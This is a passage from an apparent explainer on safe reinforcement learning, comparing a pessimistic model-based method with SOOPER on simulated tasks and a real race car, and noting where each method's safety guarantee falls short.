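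Vignola and colleagues compared the method with SOOPER on five simulated tasks, starting both from the same recorded data. They ran it 25 times on each task, with five different starting policies. It stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than the safe methods in the comparison. A similar algorithm without pessimism about cost, started from the same data, broke the limit on some tasks.

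They then repeated the race car experiment with a cost limit of 15, in three runs of 75 episodes each. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that averaged the cost predictions incurred higher costs. They did not compare the method directly with SOOPER on the real car.

A good start combined with a pessimistic choice of policy can therefore be enough. But the method's safety theorem applies to a different type of model from the neural networks used to drive the car, and it assumes that at least one sampled model is close to the truth. If all five networks miss the same danger, nothing intervenes during the episode. SOOPER's forecast would miss that danger too, but its running total includes the cost the robot has already incurred. After enough unsafe steps, the total reaches the limit and the conservative policy takes over, whatever the model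 predicts. This helps when many small violations add up, but it can't prevent a single serious accident.
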